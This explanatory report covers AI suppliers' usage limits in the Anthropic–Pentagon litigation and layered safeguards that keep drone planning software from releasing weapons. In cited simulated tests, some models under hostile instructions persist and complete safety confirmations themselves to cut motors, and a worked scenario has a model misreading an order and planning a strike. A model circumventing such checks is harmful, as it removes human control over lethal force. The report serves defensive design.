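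In California, Judge Rita Lin read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, which did not include openly insisting on a contract term. She also struck down Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government had conceded that the order had no basis in statute. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington applied a broader definition, which covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the risk existed even if Anthropic could not touch the model after deployment. The judges saw "no reason to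 doubt" the company's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but they held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading would protect a supplier that publishes its limits. Under the majority's reading, even a published limit can justify exclusion if the supplier trains it into the model.

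The two rulings can both be in effect. The California injunction still blocks the designation under the narrower law, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. According to Mondaq, contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all activities involving Anthropic.

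On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

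### What other suppliers accept

Hegseth's January order applies to every AI supplier, including OpenAI and Google. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" with no exception adds no limit on autonomous strikes, so its model would be allowed to run an autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's own reviews.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone, but the same statement from Anthropic said that OpenAI itself had since described the deal as confusing. Amodei runs a competitor, so his description is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

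A supplier's limit on weapons matters most when it goes beyond existing rules. A term barring a model from directing autonomous weapons restricts the military even where the law would allow them. But if the ban applies only where law or policy requires human control, it mostly repeats Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking the supplier.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, argues that the federal government, including Congress, should decide the terms of war, and that no company should. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology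 creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

The best evidence for this concern comes from Michael, who said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two limits. At the bridge, such a call would put a company employee between the officer and the decision to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

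Anthropic replies that it never wanted to run operations. Amodei said the Pentagon makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, but the claim rested on a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

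Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is also different from commanding an army, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer answers much of the complaint about a veto, but less of it during a war, because a force that builds its work around one model cannot replace it quickly, and the government itself allowed six months.

Anthropic's second argument is that a supplier knows where its models fail. In January 2026 Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not believe Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could cause. Yet it says in its complaint that it has never tested Claude for that use. The lack of testing is a good reason not to vouch for the model, but it doesn't prove the model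 would fail.

The Pentagon can answer that it tests models itself, and that Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of any weapon. Those tests could show how a model performs with a particular sensor and missile, which the supplier may never see. But the supplier has seen the same model fail in other settings, and if the Pentagon is in a hurry to buy, it has reason to consider what the supplier learned from those failures.

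The two sides were further apart on weapons than they may seem. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But "involvement" can include only monitoring a weapon. Anthropic's limit could have constrained the AI-initiated systems in the Pentagon's April doctrine, so by accepting it the Pentagon would have given up options it wanted to keep.

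### What a supplier's ban adds

At the bridge, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would forbid the software from selecting the truck and firing on its own. It would probably allow the software to propose the truck, choose the missile and send the fire order once the officer approved. The assistant's first constraint would forbid the software from sending that order. The ban also does not protect nation B's patrol or require a record of overrides.

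A contractual ban gives the military's lawyers and engineers a written reason to refuse a forbidden use, and it lets them know before purchase which uses the supplier will not vouch for. It is also harder for officials to remove quietly, because the Pentagon can waive its own review of a weapon but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. In Anthropic's case, the attempt to change the contract led to a public fight. On a classified network, though, the supplier would normally learn of a breach only if someone on the military side reported it.

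Training a refusal into the model avoids that problem, but an American supplier that does so may lose its defence business under the Washington ruling. The majority worried that Anthropic might block functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. That concern should not arise when the military itself orders the refusal. If nation A wants a model that will not prepare a strike, it should write the refusal into its requirements and test for it before accepting delivery.

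## How software is kept from releasing a weapon

Training a model to refuse is one of the weaker barriers to planning software releasing a weapon. Stronger barriers limit what the model's output can do, and the strongest keep the weapon from firing no matter what the software produces. The table lists these barriers from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
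| An instruction to the model, such as "never plan a strike" | Strike plans from a model that follows its instructions | The model understands each request, and nobody talks it out of the rule |
| Trained refusal | Plain requests for a strike, with or without an instruction | The request looks like a strike |
| Fixed list of permitted tools | Any action that has no tool | No permitted tool has the same effect as a missing one |
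| Plan format with no field for weapon release | A release order inside a plan | No later software treats a waypoint or a note as a release order |
| Independent checker | Plans that break a measurable rule | The rule is right and the data are correct |
| Separately authorised release channel | Release orders from anyone without the credential | The assistant cannot obtain or use the credential |
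| Physical arming switch | Release while the switch is off, even if all the software fails | People leave it off until someone approves an attack, and the drone is not itself the weapon |

Armed forces already use arming switches and separate weapon controls. The tool lists, plan formats and checkers described below come from research on civil drones. The design for a planning assistant with all seven barriers is inferred from that military practice and civil research.

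### From a tool call to a flight command

A language model produces text, so it can fly a drone only if other software turns that text into commands. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, describe such software, which they call DroneServer. It connects two standards. AI applications use the Model Context Protocol to call outside tools, and most open-source drones receive their commands through MAVLink. A take-off goes through these steps:

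1. The server sends a list of its 98 tools to a host application, which passes the list to the model.
2. The model requests a tool and supplies values, such as take-off to 20 metres.
3. The host application sends the request to the server.
4. The server checks the caller's identity and permissions, the drone's state and the danger of the command. It then compares the values with fixed limits on altitude, speed and position.
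5. If the request passes, the server converts it into a MAVLink command.
6. The autopilot acknowledges the command and flies it.

The model can reach the aircraft only through the server, which checks every request because the model is, in Ramos Silva and Burke's words, an "untrusted commander". The checks add about 0.12 milliseconds to a typical call, too little to justify leaving them out for speed.

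A model can call only the tools it is given, so a short tool list restricts it strongly. DroneServer's list is long, however, and includes tools that cut the motors, drive actuators and rewrite autopilot settings. A planning assistant needs only tools that read data and submit drafts. Long lists also tend to contain two ways of doing the same thing. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their emergency-stop tool could cut the motors without the confirmation that the dedicated motor-cutting tool required, and they fixed this. On an armed drone, a general-purpose actuator command could release a weapon even if the designers had deliberately left out a release tool.

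Their tests also show why a model must not be able to confirm its own request. For a dangerous command, the server replies with a warning and a single-use code, which the caller must send back within a short time. In simulated flights with hostile instructions, the server rejected forged codes and refused a climb to 5,000 metres. But some models kept trying, completed the confirmation properly because they could read the code in the server's reply, and cut the motors in flight or on the ground.

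In 110 trials of requests to fly far beyond the permitted area, the fixed limits kept every aircraft inside it. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the strongest protection their design can offer is to combine fixed limits with a second step outside the model's channel, but they have not yet built that step. They wrote the attacks themselves and ran them against a simulator, and they warn that this is not an independent security test.

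### A plan format without a weapon field

Limits on tools govern single commands. A plan format can limit a whole mission. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, built a planner for civil drones whose language model normally runs once per mission. It returns a short explanation and an ordered list of actions. The request "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" becomes:

takeoff(5), forward(3)

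A separate program, the executor, performs these actions in order. The set of possible actions is fixed, so an inspector can read all of it before any flight. A military format could have fields for waypoints, orbits, camera tasks and times, but none for releasing a weapon.

The format also has to restrict the values in each field. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of another protocol, designed for small controllers, in which ordinary format validation rejected none of 138 attempts to use capabilities the caller did not have. A stricter version, which listed each capability and its permitted range, rejected all of them.

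Free text is another weakness. If the format has a box for notes to the crew, a model could write "engage on arrival" there. A person might read this as an order, or another language model later in the process might act on it. The crew's software should display such notes but never execute them.

### The checker in PEACE

The planner in PEACE cannot send its actions straight to the autopilot. A separate safety layer checks each movement command against an altitude band and a geofence (a boundary on the map around the take-off point). It handles altitude and geofence breaches differently.

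If the requested altitude h lies outside the band, the layer replaces it with the nearest permitted value:

h′ = min(max(h, h_min), h_max)

With a band from 5 to 50 metres, a request for 80 metres becomes 50. This is called clamping. A breach of the geofence instead aborts the command. If the fence were a circle of radius R, a point x metres east and y metres north of take-off would pass only when

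√(x² + y²) ≤ R

If the radius is 200 metres, a waypoint 300 metres away would fail. The layer reports the failure to the planner, and the language model can try a limited number of times to write a new plan using current information about the drone and its surroundings.

The layer uses only geometry, so engineers can verify it without understanding the language model. Uysal and colleagues tested the system in a simulator on 108 written instructions, including eight that asked for a safety violation. They describe the results as preliminary and give no success rates, so the experiment shows that the design can work but not how often. Instructions with explicit distances produced the most reliable plans. Searches for objects depended on the detector, and in multi-step missions an unnoticed failure could spoil later steps.

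A military planner should not copy the clamping. Its checker should reject the plan and show the reason. Suppose airspace staff have given nation A's drone a corridor between 1,000 and 1,200 metres, and a planner requests 1,400. Clamping keeps the drone in the corridor, but the crew may now have a camera view that nobody planned. Any silent correction after a person has approved a plan means that the drone flies a different plan from the one approved.

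Automatic replanning is useful when a route crosses a fence, since the planner can look for another way round. It is dangerous when the rule concerns force, because the model can learn from each refusal what to change before it tries again. DroneServer's persistent models illustrate this danger. A plan that fails a rule about weapons should go to a person, with no further automatic attempts.

A checker can also fail when its rule is correct but the number it checks is wrong. Drone software measures height from sea level, from the take-off point or downward from a reference point. In DroneServer's code, Ramos Silva and Burke found five cases where confusion between these had turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. A correct plan can also become wrong after take-off. PEACE responds to a moving object or a new obstacle only when an action fails, so it could keep following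 a route across ground that a patrol had just entered. The checker for the drone at the bridge therefore has to run again during the flight.

### Arkin's ethical governor

A geofence cannot check whether an attack is lawful. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor," software meant to make that check. He described it in a 2007 technical report and developed it in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The name refers to the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast.

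The governor would stand between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It represents the laws of war and the rules of engagement as two sets of constraints. Prohibitions forbid an attack, for example on protected property. Obligations come from orders and require one. In simplified form:

attack permitted = no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies

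The robot does not fire unless it has an obligation to. If it has one and no prohibition applies, the governor estimates the civilian harm, compares it with the target's military importance, and looks for a weapon and firing position that would reduce the harm. In a simulated demonstration by Arkin's team, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location.

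Arkin argued that such a robot might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it would not feel fear or want revenge. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected that sensors could not reliably tell combatants from civilians. Without that ability, the governor would apply its rules to wrong information.

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic objected instead that nobody can program judgments of proportionality in advance. Better sensors would answer much of Sharkey's objection but not this one. Arkin could reply that soldiers also misjudge proportionality, sometimes badly. That is a reason to test the software against soldiers, which his simulations did not do.

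A planning assistant can use the prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor as a veto, for example to block a plan to fly an armed drone low over a hospital. In Arkin's design, a robot that passes the governor's check may fire, but a plan that passes the assistant's check should only become eligible for a person to consider.

### NATO's separation of aircraft and weapon

The barriers after the checker do not need to judge a plan at all. They give control of the aircraft and control of the weapon to different people or programs. NATO has a standard that supports this, STANAG 4586, which defines messages between drones and control stations so that one ally can operate another's aircraft. Its third edition has five levels:

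| Level | What the control station may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

A higher interoperability level does not include the lower ones, so a station with level 4 can steer the drone without controlling its payload. An early NATO slide, *Interoperability Levels*, shows an older scheme in which level 4 did include level 3, so permission to steer would also have given the station control of the payload.

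The standard counts weapons as payload, in a category called "stores". NATO lets level 3 apply to each payload station separately, so Nation A could give its assistant the camera station and withhold the missile station. Without this separation, a program that pointed the camera would also control the missile. The standard has a separate command message for stores, and a control station must send and answer only the messages that match its authorised level.

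This filter is useful as a barrier, though NATO wrote STANAG 4586 to help allies work together rather than to restrain AI. The filter is part of the control station's software, so it depends on correct settings and on nobody tampering with them. The standard's messages for uploading a route also include a "Payload Action Waypoint", and NATO's definition of waypoint control covers weapons as well as aircraft and sensors. A force that blocked only the stores command might therefore leave another way to release a weapon, depending on how its aircraft handled such waypoints. SAI Global's *STANAG 4586* (2017) lists a later edition as current, so engineers would need to check these details against that edition.

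### The release channel and the arming switch

A separately authorised release channel adds a credential, such as a cryptographic key, that only the weapon's authorised operators hold. The assistant has no copy and cannot trigger its use through another program. NATO notes that aircraft and payload commands may travel over independent data links. If the links are separate, even an intruder who controlled the assistant and its network connection would have no link to the missile.

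The channel does not protect against a careless person with the right key. It also fails if engineers let the planning software trigger it automatically after a human approves something on a screen. Maven comes close to that arrangement because it sends fire orders to artillery once a human approves. The operator should have to start the release on a separate control after reading what the weapon will attack.

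Hardware can block a release even when software has issued the order. Combat aircraft have a master arm switch for this purpose. MIL-STD-1760, the American standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and its weapons, provides a dedicated "release consent" signal. The weapon can receive commands over the ordinary data connection, but it should not act on a safety-critical command unless the consent signal is present.

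On a drone, the pilot's switch is on the ground and its signal reaches the aircraft through software and a radio link, so the switch is less independent of software than one wired to the weapon in a cockpit. If a flight is only meant to watch a road, the ground crew can prevent a release more reliably by leaving a safety pin in the weapon or leaving the missile off the aircraft.

### The states of a plan

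People also need control over which plans a drone flies. The assistant can provide this through five states:

draft → checked → awaiting human → approved → expired

A separate program, here called the gateway, stores the state and enforces the changes.

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The assistant has written or changed a plan | The assistant submits it, and the checker passes or rejects it |
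| Checked | The plan has passed the fixed rules | The gateway sends it to an authorised person |
| Awaiting human | The drone may not fly the plan yet | The person approves it or returns it, or time runs out |
| Approved | The drone may fly this version | The time limit passes, or a change sends the plan back to draft |
| Expired | Permission has ended | The assistant may submit a new draft |

The assistant can write any number of drafts, but it cannot move one from "awaiting human" to "approved". To do that, a person must enter their own credential on a device the assistant does not control. The next section covers what the person sees before deciding, which matters just as much.

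Approval should apply to one exact version of a plan for a limited time. DroneServer's confirmation codes work in this way: in its safety tests, the server rejected codes that were forged, expired, already used or meant for a different command. The gateway can apply a similar test whenever the drone is about to start a plan:

may fly = genuine approval AND unchanged plan AND time remaining AND latest check passed

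The mission's state, including its permissions, must not exist only in the language model's memory of the conversation. When a model supervised a long simulated survey flight, six of the nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute failures in multi-step missions partly to the fact that only the model held the mission's overall state, while the tools gave misleading progress reports. They recommend that whichever component holds the state should also report it. The gateway holds the permissions, so if the assistant tells the crew that a plan is approved, the gateway should ignore the claim and check its own record.

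An approved flight plan lets the drone fly and point its camera, but it never opens the release channel. Opening that channel requires a separate decision by the engagement authority. The screen should therefore always show what has been approved, as in "route approved until 14:20".

### When the link drops or data go missing

Software must never treat a missing answer as approval. DroneServer follows this principle by blocking a command when its checks hit an internal error. When information about the drone is missing or out of date, the server refuses to start the motors, take off, fly to a new place or begin a mission. It still accepts commands to hold position, return or land. Ramos Silva and Burke describe this as a policy about energy, since it permits commands that remove energy from the flight and refuses those that add it.

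A lost link is harder to deal with because the drone may already have its orders. In one simulated test, a scripted program with no language model flew a survey of almost 38 minutes. The program lost contact with the aircraft for four minutes, and the aircraft kept flying because the waypoints were already in its autopilot. This is useful in a survey, but an armed drone could keep flying a plan after a gateway on the ground has marked it as expired. The drone therefore needs its own clock and its own copy of the time limit.

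A reasonable set of defaults, inferred from these designs, would treat the aircraft and the weapon differently:

| What is missing | Aircraft | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the ground | Follows a lost-link route that people approved before take-off | Locked, and earlier attack approvals lapse |
| Reliable position | Uses the autopilot's emergency procedure | Locked |
| Recent friendly positions | Stays on its approved orbit if that is still safe, and starts no new route | Locked |
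| A reply from the checker | Continues the approved plan and accepts no changes | Locked |

The assistant's rules for a weapon after a lost link are stricter than American policy has been. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred a drone with a semi-autonomous weapon from selecting and attacking new targets after losing its link, but it did not bar an attack on a target that a person had already selected. Under the assistant's rules, that earlier approval would lapse, because operators could no longer call off the attack if they learned, for example, that a targeted truck was carrying harmless cargo such as pipes.

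The constraint gives up some ability to attack under jamming so that a person keeps control up to the moment of release. An enemy who can jam the link can prevent the attack, and commanders facing heavy jamming will want weapons that continue without the link.

### The barriers at the bridge

At 14:02 the detector labels the truck a rocket launcher. The officer is busy and types "take care of the truck". The model wrongly treats this as an order to attack and plans a low pass over the bridge that ends in a good firing position.

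The instruction and the training have already failed because the model did not recognise its own plan as a strike. It looks for a tool to fire the weapon, finds none, and writes "engage" in the notes, which the crew's software displays but does not execute. The checker then rejects the draft because the low pass leaves the approved altitude band and comes too close to nation B's patrol. The officer sees the reason, notices the misunderstanding and asks for a longer look at the truck. The assistant submits a wider orbit, which passes the check, and the officer approves it until 14:20.

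The missile station stays locked throughout, and the release channel receives nothing. The model's mistake causes a delay of about a minute. Without the checker, the officer might have approved a dangerous route, but the missile would still have needed a separate release.

A wider orbit could make an attack much more likely if it happened to be an excellent firing position, even though it would break no altitude or distance rule and contain no release command.

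### A plan that makes a strike likely

Planning software can contribute to an attack without controlling a weapon. A new route can bring a targeted truck within range. A change of timing can bring the drone over a bridge just as the truck stops there, or leave so little fuel that an officer has to decide during the first pass whether to strike. If an attack is already approved for a certain period, moving the drone's arrival into that period may determine whether the attack happens.

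Conditional instructions could tie an attack more directly to the route. The edition of NATO's drone standard described above allows a control station to store an activity with a condition, such as happening after waypoint 3. Activities can involve the payload as well as the aircraft. If an aircraft accepted a weapon action in this form, moving waypoint 3 would move the attack, even though the planner had edited only the route.

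Sensors can also be part of an attack. The standard uses a single command message for cameras and lasers, and a laser can guide another aircraft's missile. The standard also defines targeting as reporting a target's position accurately enough for a weapon's fire control. An assistant that controlled the camera station could therefore help destroy the truck even if its own drone carried no weapon. Nation A should separate permission to use the laser from permission to use the camera, and stop the assistant from sending coordinates to any unit that can fire.

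A simple rule would hold every change that brings an armed drone within weapon range. It would be unworkable at the bridge. A missile can reach several kilometres, so nearly every orbit with a useful view of the truck would be in range, and the officer would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. A narrower rule would hold a change for a person's decision if it does any of the following:

- It alters the time, place or condition of a stored weapon action.
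- It uses weapon data, such as a release range, an attack heading or a time for the weapon to arrive.
- It switches on a laser or sends a target's coordinates to a unit with weapons.
- It aims the aircraft at a person, vehicle or building, or leaves it unable to turn away.

These tests check the plan's inputs and effects, so software does not have to guess what the officer or the model intended. They can still miss a model that chooses a firing position without using any weapon data, either by chance or because its training data contained many such orbits. In that case, the release channel still keeps the missile on the aircraft, but it cannot remove the pressure on an officer who finds the drone perfectly placed with ten minutes of fuel left.

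A stricter force could freeze the route as soon as anyone nominates the truck and let only a pilot change it. That would prevent the assistant from choosing a route that makes an attack more likely, but it would also stop it from finding the second view that might reveal the pipes. The freeze could therefore cause the mistake it was meant to prevent. The narrower rule seems better for a drone whose weapon has its own lock.

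### One-way attack drones

A one-way attack drone carries a warhead into its target, so it has no separate missile for software to hold back. NATO's definition of uncrewed aircraft includes expendable ones with a lethal payload but excludes cruise missiles. Level 4 control of a one-way attack drone can amount to control of the weapon, because the aircraft itself strikes the target. Withholding control of the payload station may keep the warhead from exploding, but the impact can still kill people.

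With a reusable drone, an altitude floor and a minimum distance from people and vehicles can prevent a deliberate crash. The checker has to relax these limits only near the landing site. A one-way drone must break both limits to hit its target, so the final part of its route is equivalent to an order to release a weapon.

Nation A could divide the flight into two legs. The assistant would plan the leg from launch to a holding area, under the ordinary sequence of states. The plan for the final leg would go through the release channel, with the engagement authority's credential and a short time limit, and the drone would reject any final leg that arrived another way. The assistant must have no way to change the final leg, because even a small shift in the last waypoint after approval could target a different vehicle.

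Many one-way drones also need a different lost-link default because they cannot land safely or return to base. Before launch, people would have to choose a place where the drone can come down if the link fails or its approval expires, and reserve enough fuel to reach it. If no such place is within range, launching may commit the force to an attack, so the engagement authority should decide before launch whether to attack.

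## How a proposed target is passed to a person with authority

Even when weapon locks prevent a launch, the assistant's second constraint requires a person to decide what the truck at the bridge is. Armed forces already make such decisions through the targeting cycle, which connects a commander's aims to attacks on particular people and objects. The main public accounts are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), which sets out American doctrine, and the 2021 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*. The Pentagon has since revised *JP 3-60*, but the 2018 edition is the latest available to the public, according to NDTV.

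Neither publication describes how planning software should pass a proposed target to a person. The assistant's escalation procedure is a design inferred from these doctrines and from proposals by serving and former officers.

### Planned targets

The American and NATO cycles have the same six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Staff study possible targets, check them and put them on lists.
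3. Staff work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect, and what else they might damage.
4. The commander approves a ranked list, and staff assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results.

Suppose intelligence staff find a depot that supplies rocket launchers. They open a folder on it and add it to a list of candidate targets. If the commander thinks the staff may have misjudged what the depot is used for, intelligence agencies can vet the target. In American practice, vetting is optional because the agencies could not examine every target, and any doubts they express do not bind the commander.

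Operations staff then check the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. This step, called validation, is the doctrine's closest equivalent to target designation, because a validated object goes onto a target list. Some valid targets go onto a restricted list, which limits how or when forces may attack them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses but friendly forces also need.

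American doctrine uses "nomination" for two steps in targeting. Staff nominate an object for study when they know little about it, and commanders later nominate validated targets for attack in a given period. The first step matters more for a planning assistant, because software that puts an object forward for study has already started the targeting process.

| Check | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
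| Nomination | Should anyone consider attacking this? | Commanders of air, land or sea forces, national agencies and headquarters staff can propose it |
| Validation | Does it serve the commander's aims, and would an attack be lawful? | In NATO, a board chaired by the joint commander or a delegate; for fast-moving targets, American operations staff |
| Positive identification | Is it reasonably certain what the object is, and where? | The joint commander sets the minimum evidence, and intelligence and operations staff assess it |
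| No-strike check | Does the law or a policy protect it? | Staff check the list, and senior authorities control removals |
| Collateral damage estimation | What civilian harm is likely? | Trained staff make the estimate, and a commander weighs it |
| Legal advice | Would this attack comply with the law? | A legal adviser gives an opinion, and the commander remains responsible |
| Approval | Should forces attack? | The engagement authority |

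NATO warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and forces need a legal assessment before any attack. If staff doubt whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not. NATO also requires formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them.

### No-strike lists and collateral damage

A no-strike list names places and objects that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of neutral countries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Damage Estimate Methodology* has separate procedures for nominating an entry, verifying it, approving it and changing its status.

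Under NATO's rules, a place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for a military purpose and its protected function has ended. For example, an empty hospital used as a command post can become a target. If doctors still treat patients there, the hospital keeps its protected status, and staff classify it as having both military and civilian uses. If NATO's political council or its supreme commander put a place on the list of protected places, forces need approval to remove it before they attack.

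Software can instantly check a location against the list and block any plan to attack a place on it. But the list contains only places that someone has thought to add. It won't include an ordinary truck, so finding no match at the bridge doesn't show whether the truck is a lawful target.

Collateral damage estimation deals with harm to people and property around a target. The lecture slides in *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2018) show five levels. The distances on the slides shrink from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4, and at level 5 staff estimate casualties. The sample entries include a barracks at level 2 and a headquarters at level 5. The headquarters entry has the note "D:250, N:12" and an instruction to attack only at night. The letters presumably stand for day and night, in which case the same bomb would be expected to harm about 20 times as many people by day. A planning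 assistant that moved the flight from night to morning to save fuel would invalidate the estimate.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the decision to strike a target or refer it to a higher authority must not rest only on a "mechanistic or numeric process". When the expected harm exceeds the limit for a region, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president. NATO refers its most sensitive targets to its supreme commander or its political council.

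### Fast-moving targets

The truck is on no list. American doctrine calls it an unanticipated target, and staff handle it through dynamic targeting, which has its own six steps:

1. **Find.** A sensor detects something that might be a target.
2. **Fix.** Staff establish its location and identity. Positive identification comes out of this step.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow it.
4. **Target.** Staff validate it, check the restrictions, estimate collateral damage and make sure that friendly forces are clear. Someone with authority then decides whether to attack.
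5. **Engage.** The order goes to the crew, who keep checking for changes that would affect the decision.
6. **Assess.** Staff look at the result.

The standards of care are the same as for the depot, though staff may know much less about the target when they decide. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can shorten the process further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say it may complete the "find" and "fix" steps almost at the same time and then go through "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Nation A's drone is such an aircraft, and software that supplied the label, location and attack options could reduce the process to seconds.

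### Why designation needs a person

Calling the truck a target releases no weapon, but it affects how people interpret what happens next. After designation, a driver who walks round to the back, perhaps to check a strap, might seem to be preparing to fire. The risk of misreading him grows when the label comes from a machine. The defence researcher Peter Layton argues that AI encourages both automation bias (accepting a machine's output without adequate checking) and a bias towards action, according to a summary of his work on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion.

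A designation also starts other work. Sensors move to follow the truck, planners choose a weapon, and staff look for a time to attack. People can stop this at any point, but each step makes an attack easier to carry out. In NATO, a place on the final ranked list amounts to a formal order to attack.

People may also know things that no sensor can detect. Nation B may have hired local builders to repair the bridge, or intelligence officers may want to follow the truck to a depot. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that judging such a scene depends on context and intent, which software cannot infer from pixels. Better software may infer more, but it could not account for an agreement that nobody had entered into its data.

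Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when the detector is good. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are launchers. A detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles would flag 9 launchers and about 50 other vehicles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
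| All vehicles | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher is:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The detector classifies about 95 percent of all vehicles correctly, but only about 15 percent of its flags are right, because launchers are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, about two-thirds of the flags would be right. The chance that a flag is right therefore depends on how common launchers are on that road, which an intelligence officer may know better than the detector's designers.

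A second look helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first. With the same error rates, the detector would flag about 8 launchers and 2 or 3 other vehicles twice, so about 77 percent of the vehicles flagged twice would be launchers. But a load of pipes can look like launch tubes from more than one angle. If the same feature causes a false flag both times, the second flag adds little evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

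A confidence score can hide all this. The commander in The Cove's account receives a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. That score does not mean there is a 94 percent chance that the truck is a launcher unless someone has checked such scores against vehicles on similar roads.

### The cost of waiting

Escalation takes time, and a real launcher can fire while the request is pending. If nation B's patrol is within range, soldiers could die because of the delay. Under American doctrine, commanders are to weigh the risks of a hasty attack against the danger of not attacking.

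Commanders can reduce the delay by making some decisions in advance. The joint commander may declare certain kinds of target time-sensitive before they appear, and say who can approve an attack and within what limits. NATO gives a sample table for this purpose, which includes these entries:

| Target | Who may approve an attack | Authorised collateral damage level |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous anti-aircraft missile system | Component commander (in charge of air, land or sea forces) | 4 |
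| Loaded Scud missile launcher | Joint task force commander | 5 |
| Enemy political leadership | NATO's supreme commander | 5 |

For the Scud launcher, the sample instruction is to "engage immediately with any available asset" if NATO forces or key infrastructure are within the launcher's range. Staff must still identify the launcher, and the joint commander keeps the authority to decide. NATO advises delegating authority to the lowest practical level wherever possible. When aircraft support ground troops, that authority can go to a controller beside the troops, who clears each weapon release.

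Delegation shortens the wait for a decision but doesn't make the label more accurate. On the invented road, a controller who approved every flag within seconds would be wrong more than five times out of six. A commander who delegates authority in advance therefore needs to set a standard of evidence as well as name a person. For example, the commander might let the drone's crew approve an attack on a launcher seen from two angles, at least 500 metres from any building, between noon and 3 p.m. If any of these conditions isn't met, the decision returns to the commander.

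NATO's targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or limit the right to use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence against an actual or imminent attack. If the launcher opens fire on nation B's patrol, the patrol can respond without waiting for anyone to review the target file.

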